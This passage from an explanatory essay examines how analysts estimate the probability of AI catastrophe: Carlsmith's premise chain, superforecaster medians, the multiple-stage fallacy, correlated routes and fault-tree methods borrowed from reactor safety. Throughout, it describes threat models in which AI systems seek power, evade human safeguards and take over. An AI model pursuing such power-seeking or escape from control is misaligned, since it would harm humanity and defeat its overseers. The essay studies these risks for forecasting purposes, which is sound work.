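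A reader who thinks the first two premises have already come true can divide them out, which leaves 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10 per cent. But Carlsmith's 40 per cent for difficulty covers both APS systems that arrive in 2030 and ones that arrive in 2065, and he remarks that fifty years is a long time to make progress on the problem. His figure might not apply if the systems arrived near the start of the period, because researchers would have had much less time, and a chain with a single end date does not show this kind of dependence on timing.

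### The superforecasters' version

Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have the argument reviewed by superforecasters, people selected for their accurate record on short-range questions. They first made forecasts in isolation, then discussed them on a shared platform, where others added their own. The figures below are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts in May 2023.

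| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| They cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
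| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate is about five times the product of their medians. This doesn't show that any of them made a mistake, because the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians. Suppose three people estimate a chain of two steps:

| | Step one | Step two, given step one | Both steps |
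|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Ben | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Cleo | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 6% |

All three multiplied correctly, and their median estimate for the whole chain is 6 per cent. Multiplying the medians for the two steps gives 1 per cent, which none of the three believes. Ana and Ben agree about the conclusion but disagree about which step is the unlikely one.

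The gap may have other causes. Forecasters could judge the overall probability directly instead of multiplying, and some may have written 1 per cent simply to mean "very unlikely". Some may have counted catastrophes that don't satisfy every premise. Others may have multiplied their estimates and felt that the result was too low. The medians alone don't show which of these mattered most.

The disagreement with Carlsmith is much easier to locate. For the first three premises together, the superforecasters' figures give 42 per cent and his give 21, so they are more worried than he is up to that point. For the last three, their figures give 0.5 per cent and his give 25, which is about fifty times as high. They think that dangerous APS systems are quite likely to be possible and tempting to build, but that people would usually prevent a trillion dollars of damage and would almost always stop such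 damage from growing into the loss of human control. Arguing about how soon powerful AI will arrive would therefore not resolve the disagreement.

Part of the disagreement over the last premise is about values. Whether a future run by AI systems would be an existential catastrophe depends on how good that future would be, and skill at predicting elections or wars doesn't obviously help in judging that. Even if the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 95 per cent for this premise, the product of their medians would have been only 0.5 per cent.

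The end date matters here too. In answer to separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, by 2070. They gave a 6 per cent chance that, if AGI arrived by then, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4 per cent, more than twice their estimate for 2070. The caution about medians applies to this product too.

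### Failing to condition on earlier stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "multiple-stage fallacy" for the alleged error of reaching a misleadingly low probability by splitting a claim into many stages and multiplying their probabilities. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and concluded that Trump would very probably fail at one of them. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis and responds to it. Yudkowsky says that forecasters fail to condition each stage on the earlier ones, overlook other ways the claim could turn out true, and avoid extreme probabilities. He adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

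He puts the failure to condition first. He thinks Silver probably estimated Trump's chances in the late primaries as they looked at the outset, when Silver should have assumed that Trump had already won the early ones. Those wins would have been evidence that Trump was a much stronger candidate than he seemed.

An example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose a developer relies on testing before release, monitoring during use and an emergency shutdown, and that catastrophe follows only if all three fail. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.8 if alignment turns out to be hard and 0.1 if it turns out to be easy. The developer thinks the two cases are equally likely, and within each case the safeguards fail independently.

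Each safeguard then fails with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45 per cent. A forecaster who multiplies 0.45 by itself three times gets 9 per cent. The correct calculation treats the two cases separately:

P(all three fail) = 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.5 × 0.512 + 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 26 per cent

The correct answer is almost three times the naive one. The product rule gives the correct answer if each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. If testing fails, that is evidence that alignment is hard, and it raises the probability of the hard case from 50 to 89 per cent. The probability that monitoring fails is then 72 per cent. If monitoring also fails, the hard case is almost certain, and the probability that the shutdown fails is 79 per cent. Multiplying the probability that testing fails, 0.45, by 0.72 and 0.79 gives the correct answer of 26 per cent.

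Forecasters can know all this and still get the estimate wrong. Yudkowsky suspects that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen. To estimate Carlsmith's fifth premise properly, a forecaster has to imagine living in a world where AI systems have sought power, evaded people's safeguards, and done a trillion dollars of damage despite any earlier warnings. That world probably has worse safeguards and less competent institutions than the forecaster expects the real one to have.

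Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related criticism in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He argues that if the first one or two stages on a list come true, some underlying force probably connects the stages. A forecaster who had doubted those stages should then put more trust in whoever listed them. Soares also thinks that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so damage on that scale should make human extinction much more likely. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this point and replied that he had been thinking of revising his fifth premise to reflect it.

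But earlier stages can also make later ones less likely. In the same exchange, Carlsmith describes a disaster in which an AI system crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone gets it under control. He thinks this would lead to research bans, close international cooperation and perhaps threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares expects most warnings to be wasted, citing how little the coronavirus pandemic had done to stop risky research on viruses, though he grants that a disaster of that size might be an exception. Estimating the probability of later stages given the damage therefore requires a view about how people react to disasters, and the two disagree about that. Carlsmith also doubts that every pair of premises is linked. He sees little reason why when powerful AI arrives should depend on how technically difficult alignment is.

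### Avoiding extreme probabilities

Soares also objects that people who want to look reasonably uncertain about each step will choose a probability near 50 per cent, and n such steps multiply to about 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>. Six steps give 1 in 64 (1.6 per cent), and three give 1 in 8 (12.5 per cent). Soares notes that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent lies between the two and worries that it came mostly from the form of the argument.

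The geometric mean of the probabilities Carlsmith gives his six premises is about 61 per cent, meaning that six premises at 61 per cent each would give about the same product. The product is very sensitive to this average. Six premises at 70 per cent each give 12 per cent, six at 80 give 26, and six at 90 give 53. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is more likely than not must therefore assign the six premises about 90 per cent each, on average, which can feel overconfident even when it is correct.

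Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument with three premises: that APS systems will be feasible, that safe ones will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy, and that the dangerous ones will disempower people on a catastrophic scale. Carlsmith gives these 65, 35 and 20 per cent, for a product of just under 5 per cent. Soares gives them roughly 85, 95 and 95 per cent, for a product of 77 per cent. He then estimated the six premises of the longer version without much deliberation, choosing 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent, and got 69 per cent. He took the drop as a sign that the longer list had biased him too, and put his real estimate above both figures.

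The drop from 77 to 69 per cent is small compared with the gap between 77 and 5, and most of that gap comes from different beliefs about AI. Soares's estimate is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for feasibility, 2.7 times for difficulty and 4.75 times for disempowerment. The superforecasters also differed from Carlsmith most over whether people could contain the harm, but in the opposite direction from Soares. Soares expects a system's abilities to jump sharply once the quality of its thinking passes some threshold, which would leave little time for correction. Carlsmith expects years of work with systems that are already advanced enough to teach researchers about the real problem, and changing the number of premises would not resolve this disagreement.

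Forecasters who avoid extreme probabilities will underestimate a chain of likely steps but overestimate a chain of very unlikely ones. If a chain has two steps whose correct probabilities are 2 per cent each, the product is 0.04 per cent. A forecaster who is uncomfortable going below 10 per cent for either step will report 1 per cent, which is twenty-five times too high. People who think the superforecasters were right to give 5 per cent for disempowerment could fairly suspect the same bias in somebody who answered 30 per cent.

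### In defence of stages

Nobody in this dispute denies the product rule. In a comment below *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a later dialogue on the forum LessWrong, one reader jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the rule is false. The reader accepts that Yudkowsky and Soares have identified real errors, but says the errors are treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly, not using many stages.

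Carlsmith points out that using very few premises, or guessing at the conclusion directly, carries a different risk, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen. His example, from the exchange with Soares, is the claim that on New Year's Day a certain person will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Anyone who assessed that claim as a whole, without multiplying the probabilities of its parts, would ignore the main reason to disbelieve it. Carlsmith thinks some claims are more conjunctive than others, and that the skill lies in identifying which conditions in each claim are actually separate. He thinks the argument about AI has at least two or three separate parts, because powerful AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

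Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's own posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replies that he made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones, looked for other routes to revival and found only very improbable ones, and wanted the answer to be high. He concedes faults in his first version, where several categories of "other" problems added up to a 75 per cent chance of failure for unspecified reasons. He also agrees that it is very hard to imagine earlier stages as vividly as if they had happened, and sees this as a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

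Kaufman's most useful evidence comes from marketing. Businesses routinely estimate what share of people will buy something by estimating the share that passes each step along the way, and he reports that this works much better than guessing the final share directly. But a business can count how many of the customers who reach the checkout go on to pay, so its figures are already conditional on the earlier steps. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. The method's success in marketing shows that it works when the conditional probabilities are good, and critics of Carlsmith doubt that anyone has good ones for AI catastrophe.

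Arguments for high risk can also face the charge of multiple-stage fallacy. In the LessWrong dialogue, one character argues that an AI may behave well while it is weaker than people and turn on them once it is stronger. Two dozen things might change between the two situations, and developers would have to get all of them right at the first attempt. The other character asks why this isn't the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. Suppose the correct probability of success is 90 per cent and somebody splits success into 24 parts. A listener who generously gives each part 95 per cent and treats the parts as independent will get 29 per cent overall. Reaching 90 per cent would require about 99.6 per cent for each part. The character compares this to an argument that image generators could never work because they would have to learn separately what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours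 go together. Image generators did learn all of these, because the problems were not independent.

The commenter answers that the forecaster should look at how the earlier stages have gone. If a team keeps discovering problems only after they occur, even if it fixes each one, that is a reason to expect it to miss the next. If it has anticipated every problem while the stakes were low, that is some reason to think it will do so again when they are high. As in any chain, the outcomes of earlier stages should change the forecaster's estimates for later ones.

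Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that such estimates omit other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith doubts that routes outside his premises account for anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Soares thinks Carlsmith's argument should make more use of them. But adding routes can create the opposite bias, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests, because a long list of alternatives can push the total probability up just as a long chain of conditions pushes it down.

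### Distributions instead of single numbers

Forecasters who give a premise a 40 per cent probability are often unsure of that figure. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest on AI forecasting, Bates keeps Carlsmith's chain but replaces the single number for each premise with a distribution, a range of values with a weight on each. The calculation draws one value for every premise, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to produce a large set of synthetic forecasts. The main result is a risk of about 1.6 per cent, and Bates argues that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent.

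The typical result of such a calculation can be far below the mean, because a single low value is enough to make the whole product small. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of each step in a six-step chain is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, depending on facts nobody yet knows, and that these facts are independent. The average for each step is 50 per cent, so the mean of the product is 1 in 64, or 1.6 per cent. (The match with Bates's headline figure is a coincidence.) The most common outcome, three high values and three low ones, gives a product of 0.9³ × 0.1³, or 0.07 per cent. This is also the median, and it is less than a twentieth of the mean.

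The mean is so much higher because of a few very dangerous worlds. There are 64 equally likely combinations of high and low values, and in the one where all six are high, the risk is 53 per cent. Across 6,400 worlds, 100 for each combination, about 100 catastrophes would occur, 53 of them in worlds where all six values were high. Most of the other worlds would be quite safe.

The mean is the relevant figure for a decision that depends on how probable the catastrophe is. A forecaster who doesn't know which of the 6,400 worlds is real should give catastrophe a probability of 100 in 6,400. Bates's 1.6 per cent is instead the geometric mean of the synthetic forecasts in *Dissolving AI Risk*, the version of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. A geometric mean gives much less weight to high forecasts than an ordinary average does. The essay leaves open whether 1.6 per cent would make fair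 betting odds.

Its own results suggest that they would not. According to a reader's summary there, the analysis gives a 33.2 per cent chance that the risk is below 1 per cent and a 7.6 per cent chance that it is above 35 per cent. The cases above 35 per cent alone then add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 per cent, to the ordinary mean, so 1.6 per cent is too low as a probability of catastrophe.

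The distributions are still useful because, unlike a single figure of 5 per cent, they can show whether most of the danger is concentrated in a small share of possible worlds. If it is, finding out which kind of world we live in could be very valuable. But someone has to choose the distributions, and whether they are linked can matter more than their shapes. Suppose that in the six-step example one unknown fact, such as the difficulty of alignment, makes all six values high or all six low. Each step is still equally likely to be at 10 or 90 per cent, but the mean for the whole chain rises from 1.6 to 27 per cent. Ignoring the link repeats the error with the three safeguards, but with the probabilities instead of the events. Carlsmith also tried drawing values from ranges and warned that the exercise failed to capture certain correlations.

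Assigning distributions to the premises can't correct a chain that has the wrong premises. *Dissolving AI Risk* uses the structure of Carlsmith's argument, so it has the same end date and also omits other routes to catastrophe.

### Checking a chain

The simplest check is to estimate the conclusion directly as well, preferably before multiplying, so that the product doesn't influence the guess. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimates differed from their products and in which direction. Neither estimate is automatically right when the two disagree, but the forecaster can work out how likely the premises would have to be for the direct estimate to hold. Someone who multiplies six premises to get 5 per cent but would have said 20 per cent without the chain needs an average premise of about 76 per cent instead of 61. If they go back through the steps and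 don't believe 76 per cent, they should lower the direct estimate. Kaufman gives an example of an inconsistency that a check like this exposes. A person who gives 50 per cent to a war, and also 50 per cent each to a war with Russia and a war with China, has contradicted themselves unless the two wars could only happen together.

Another check is to divide the same argument into different premises and see whether the estimate changes. Carlsmith did this with his three-premise version and again got about 5 per cent. He doubted that it removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. The comparison still reveals beliefs he had not stated. In the short version, he gives the premise about difficulty 35 per cent, without assuming strong incentives. In the long version, he gives it 40 per cent if incentives are strong,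 and gives strong incentives a probability of 80 per cent. These figures are consistent only if he would give the premise about 15 per cent when incentives are weak, because 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35. He can then ask whether he believes the 15 per cent. A new list of premises from somebody who has never seen the first one would be a stronger test.

The most informative way to re-divide the argument is often by whatever links the stages. In the safeguards example, a forecaster can start by asking whether alignment is hard, then estimate the probability of the failures under each answer. This avoids the mistake, and the forecaster doesn't have to calculate how much one failure should change their mind about the next. Carlsmith recommends something similar in his reply to Soares. If one factor drives several premises, it should become a separate premise, though the forecaster must also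 allow for the conclusion coming true without it.

Soares proposes also estimating the chance of a good outcome, by listing things that must all go right. In his illustration, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to look reasonable might give these 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which leaves a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares does not offer these as his own numbers. Carlsmith had already restated his premises in optimistic terms, for example as a 35 per cent chance that APS systems will not be feasible, and concluded that the chance of avoiding the catastrophe was about 95 per cent. This may help readers who think that a low number is always the sceptical choice, but it is equivalent to his original calculation. Humanity is still safe if any one of six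 things goes right, so probabilities near 50 per cent give a chance of safety near 63 in 64.

Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that none of the three conditions is strictly necessary. People might survive with less time, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If the chance of survival were 50 per cent whenever at least one condition failed, the overall chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61 per cent.

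If a forecaster puts the chain to catastrophe at 5 per cent and the chain to survival at 22.5 per cent, the remaining 72.5 per cent covers futures that neither chain describes. The forecaster has to decide how likely those futures are to end badly, and that decision will affect the final estimate far more than adjusting the premises again.

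## Combining several routes and their common causes

Carlsmith's six premises describe one route to catastrophe, so even a perfect estimate of the probability that all six are true leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. To estimate the total risk, a forecaster has to list the other routes, estimate the probability of each and work out how far they overlap.

### Four kinds of route

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six risks that researchers often discuss: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The routes to these outcomes differ mainly in how events unfold. The four kinds of route most relevant here are misuse, sudden takeover, gradual accumulation and interacting crises.

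Misuse is the simplest route. In Chin's model of the weapons route, an AI system has knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, a malicious person uses that knowledge to make and release one, and many people die. This can happen even if the system has no goals of its own.

In a sudden takeover, the AI itself acts against people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the "decisive" route and illustrates it with Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. In this example, the system acquires computing power, which makes it better at planning how to acquire more. Once it has access to factories, power grids and communications, scarcity no longer limits its growth. Carlsmith's chain is closest to this route, although his premises also allow for many systems and a slower loss of control.

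Kasirzadeh contrasts it with an "accumulative" route, in which smaller harms weaken society over the years until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, fabricated news has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

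One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that no past civilisation was as interconnected as ours, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could reach every country, but not why it would be permanent. Survivors would still have land, tools and books, so a forecaster using this route needs to add a condition that stops them from rebuilding.

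Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more detail how separate harms could make one another worse. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues a goal without limit, as the hypothetical paperclip maximizer does. He then makes three claims, arguing only that each is plausible enough to take seriously: AI will cause several distinct harms, their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum of the separate harms, and the result will be an existential catastrophe.

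The second claim depends on society's capacity to respond. Suppose a country's hospitals can treat 10,000 emergency patients a week. They could treat everyone if a cyberattack injured 7,000 people or an epidemic produced 7,000 patients, but if both happened in the same week, 4,000 people would go without treatment. Bales describes four ways in which AI could reduce this capacity. Rising inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state, repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, rich people who can buy their own protection could lose interest in helping, and disinformation could stop people from agreeing on what is wrong. He also notes that one harm might prevent others, for example if a dramatic accident leads to regulation.

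In Bales's account, a weakened society could end in any of three catastrophes. A few people could gain extreme and lasting power. Competition could push governments and companies to hand so many decisions to AI that nobody could take them back. Or AI systems could seize control, which would take less ability and involve less risk for them than in a well-functioning society.

These kinds of route overlap. The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's story could be an act of misuse, and Bales's crises can end in a takeover. A forecaster who estimates the probabilities of misuse, accumulation and takeover separately and then adds them could count the same future three times. One remedy is to assign each future to a single route by a fixed rule, such as by the event that made the harm irreversible. The routes are then mutually exclusive, so the forecaster can add their probabilities.

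### Soares's argument that ruin is disjunctive

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90 per cent. He thinks humanity survives in only a narrow range of possible outcomes, and that most of the others are ruin. He was responding to people who thought his forecast depended on an unlikely piece of bad luck.

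He groups the things that have to go right under three headings. The state of the world has to allow a good outcome, which requires, among other things, that at least one leading developer has a way to use an aligned system to prevent disaster and enough time to build one. Researchers have to solve alignment, which requires noticing every lethal problem early enough to fix it. The organisation that gets there first has to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, without leaking the technology. The argument is disjunctive because a failure under any one heading is enough for ruin.

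Suppose each of the three headings has a 60 per cent chance of going right. If they are independent, the chance that all three go right is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, which leaves about a 78 per cent chance of ruin.

Soares anticipates the objection that this is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agrees that the headings are correlated, because they all depend on how competent humanity turns out to be, and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities. An illustration, with numbers that are not his, assumes an even chance that humanity is competent, in which case each heading goes right 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise each goes right only 25 per cent of the time. The average for each is still 60 per cent, but the chance that all three go right doubles to 44 per cent. Soares is pessimistic because he thinks he already knows how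 competent humanity is, and he cites the American government's early obstruction of private COVID testing. If the chance of competence is only 10 per cent, the chance of survival in the same example falls to 10 per cent. His conclusion therefore depends much more on his view of human competence than on the number of headings.

Critics reply that each claim that "any one failure is enough" depends on unstated conditions. In a comment on the post, titotal objects that Soares assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. The commenter adds that AI systems might do things people don't want without causing extinction. If a failure under Soares's headings led to ruin only when an AI also tried to take power (say a 50 per cent chance) and then succeeded (another 50 per cent), the chance of ruin in the example with independent failures would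 fall from 78 to about 20 per cent.

Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, defends the missing premise. He argues that evolution never selected people for scientific ability, so machines designed for it should be able to surpass them easily. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go against itself for roughly 72 hours and overtook some 2,500 years of human thought about the game. He concedes that this strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that the same would hold for scientific work that depends on physical data. Go is also an unusually favourable case, because a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything outside the computer.

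*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2023) makes a similar argument. It holds that AI able to do science could quickly outperform people because it has many advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, that "individually suffice". But speed suffices only if enough hardware is available, research is held back by slow thinking rather than slow experiments, and people leave the system running. If each condition has a 70 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, there is a 34 per cent chance that all three hold. With two independent advantages that each have a 34 per cent chance of sufficing, the chance that at least one suffices is 57 per cent.

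Mackie's formula for the house fire is both disjunctive and conjunctive, because it lists alternatives, each of which is a set of conditions that must all hold. Whether the risk looks conjunctive or disjunctive therefore depends on which level of the tree someone examines. Soares and his critics disagree most about what happens after the first failure. He expects almost any serious failure to be fatal, while they think people would often have further chances to recover.

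### The arithmetic of overlap

Suppose a forecaster gives three routes probabilities of 4, 3 and 2 per cent. The total can't be lower than 4 per cent, which is the answer if the two smaller routes occur only in futures where the largest does. It can't be higher than 9 per cent, which is the answer if no two of them ever occur together. If the routes are independent, the total is

1 − (0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98) = 8.7 per cent

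If each route to catastrophe is unlikely, a forecaster who assumes the routes are independent will get almost the same total probability as one who adds their probabilities together. That sum is the maximum possible total, and the independent estimate comes close to it because independent rare events seldom coincide.

A common cause can lower the total probability considerably. Suppose all three routes require that governments and companies have lost the ability to respond quickly to an AI emergency, which has a probability of 10 per cent. If they have lost it, the routes have probabilities of 40, 30 and 20 per cent. The routes' overall probabilities are therefore still 4, 3 and 2 per cent, but if nothing else links the routes, the total is 0.10 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80), or 6.6 per cent.

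| | Independent routes | Routes with a shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 8.7% | 6.6% |
| Somebody blocks the largest route | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Somebody halves the chance of the shared condition | – | 3.3% |
| Somebody eliminates the shared condition | – | 0% |

When the routes share a condition, blocking the most probable route lowers the total probability of catastrophe by only 2.2 percentage points, although that route's own probability is 4 per cent. This is because in many of the futures where it would have caused a catastrophe, another route causes one anyway. Halving the probability of the shared condition lowers the total more than blocking the most probable route completely.

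Learning whether the shared condition holds would also change the forecast much more than evidence about a single route would. The total would rise from 6.6 to 66 per cent if the condition holds and fall to zero if it does not.

Real common causes are seldom strictly necessary for catastrophe. The weakened society Bales describes makes takeover easier, but takeover could happen without it, so restoring society's capacity to respond would reduce the risk without eliminating it. Restoring that capacity could also be much harder than blocking one route, for example by screening orders for dangerous DNA. A forecaster can compare the two measures only by estimating how much each would reduce the total risk and what resources it would take.

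When several routes to catastrophe share a cause, they are more likely to occur together. This lowers the probability that at least one occurs, provided each route's own probability stays the same. When the safeguards against one route share a cause of failure, that route becomes more likely, because it requires all of them to fail. An analyst who assumes independence throughout can therefore underestimate the probability of each route and overestimate the effect of combining them, and these errors may not cancel out.

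### The Reactor Safety Study

Jackson and colleagues identify the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophe in a complex system. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, led the team, which examined two American plants in detail. They drew an event tree for each initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe. They then used fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail, based on records for parts such as pumps and valves and on estimates of human error. Finally, they added up the probabilities of the sequences that ended in a melted core and estimated how much radiation would escape, where the weather would carry it and how many people it would harm.

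The study's central estimate was about one core melt per 20,000 years of operation for a single reactor. Its summary concluded that, with 100 reactors, an accident killing at least 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite killing that many, roughly once in a million years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the panel endorsed the use of event trees and fault trees but concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers. The problems included limited data and the difficulty of accounting for common causes. The panel could not say whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

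Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. This broadly fitted the study, since Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had most worried regulators.

The later record is harder to interpret. American power reactors have operated for about 4,500 reactor-years, and the only core melt at a large plant was at Three Mile Island. If the true rate were the estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years, there would be about a 20 per cent chance of at least one melt in that time, so a single accident is weak evidence against the estimate. Reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, for which the estimate implies one melt, but five large reactors have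 melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. However, the study covered only American plants, and Chernobyl's Soviet design was very different.

At Fukushima, a single tsunami flooded the site and knocked out the backup power that three reactors needed, and all three melted. If each had an independent one-in-20,000 chance of melting in a given year, the chance of all three melting in the same year would be one in 8 trillion. The common cause also affects how strongly the record of five melts counts against the estimate. If the expected number is one, the probability of five or more independent melts is about 0.4 per cent. Counting Fukushima as one accident reduces the five to three, and the probability of three or more is about 8 per cent.

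The study gives more reason to use its method for AI than to trust the numbers the method produces. It drew attention to the right kind of accident four years before one happened, but its estimate of the overall rate was much less certain than stated.

### Missing branches

A fault tree can also mislead when a branch is missing. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each branch would account for. The full tree had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems".

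People who saw the full fault tree assigned about 8 per cent of car failures to the seventh branch, "all other problems", and 39 per cent to the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches combined. Another group saw the tree without those three branches. Their share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47 per cent, but they put it at only 14 per cent. Car mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches.

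A forecaster who studies a list of routes to AI catastrophe and then adds a little probability for "anything else" is in much the same position as the second group. The experiment suggests that even an expert will add too little. The participants at least knew from experience how cars fail, whereas nobody has seen an AI catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues note that many current AI risk models may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios.

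But Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people think it more important. Somebody who lists misuse by terrorists, criminals and governments separately may assign more probability to the three together than they would have to misuse as a whole. Leaving routes out biases the total downwards and dividing them finely biases it upwards, so a forecaster should try both a short list and a long one.

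### Assessing AI risk in bands

Analysts have adapted the reactor engineers' approach to AI in several ways. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from two differences between AI and a reactor. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can divide a power network into generators, lines and transformers. An AI system can also develop ways of failing that its designers never imagined.

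Their method therefore begins with the characteristics of the system and not with a list of familiar accidents:

1. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. They look for dangers that arise when the system does something well as well as when it does something badly.
2. They trace routes between these characteristics and harms in society, working in both directions.
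3. They place the likelihood and severity of each route in broad bands, with neighbouring bands differing by something like a factor of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions.
4. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating likelihood with the formula

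P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Bands make uncertainty explicit, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If each of the three factors is between 1 and 10 per cent, the product is between one in a million and one in a thousand. That may be precise enough to decide which of two very different risks deserves attention first, but not to tell whether a risk has doubled.

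In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) also accept that precise numbers are not always feasible. They point to the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which uses categories of likelihood and impact to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

### Estimating each step of an attack

Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, aim for actual numbers, such as the probability that AI-assisted cyberattacks will cause more than a stated amount of damage in a year. Their method has six steps:

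1. **Choose scenarios.** In their cyber example, combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities. They narrow these down by asking which have happened before, which are realistic and which AI would change most.
2. **Break each scenario into quantities.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage if the whole attack works.
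3. **Estimate the risk without AI**, using past frequencies and case studies.
4. **Choose indicators of what AI can do.** These are mostly benchmarks, standard sets of tasks used to test AI systems.
5. **Estimate how AI changes each quantity.** Experts say what the value would be if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the estimates** into a distribution for the total risk.

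Small increases in several quantities can multiply into a large increase in expected damage. Suppose that without AI, 20 groups each make 5 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed and each success causes $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Suppose AI raises the number of groups to 30, the attempts per group to 10, the success rate to 4 per cent and the damage per success to $15 million. None of these quantities has more than doubled, but the expected damage is nine times as high, at $180 million a year.

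In the fifth step, the experts make estimates alone, then discuss and revise them. For each quantity, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. The analysts then turn each answer into a distribution. For probabilities, they use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that covers only values between 0 and 1. For example, the Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 9 peaks at 20 per cent and has about 90 per cent of its weight between 8 and 47 per cent.

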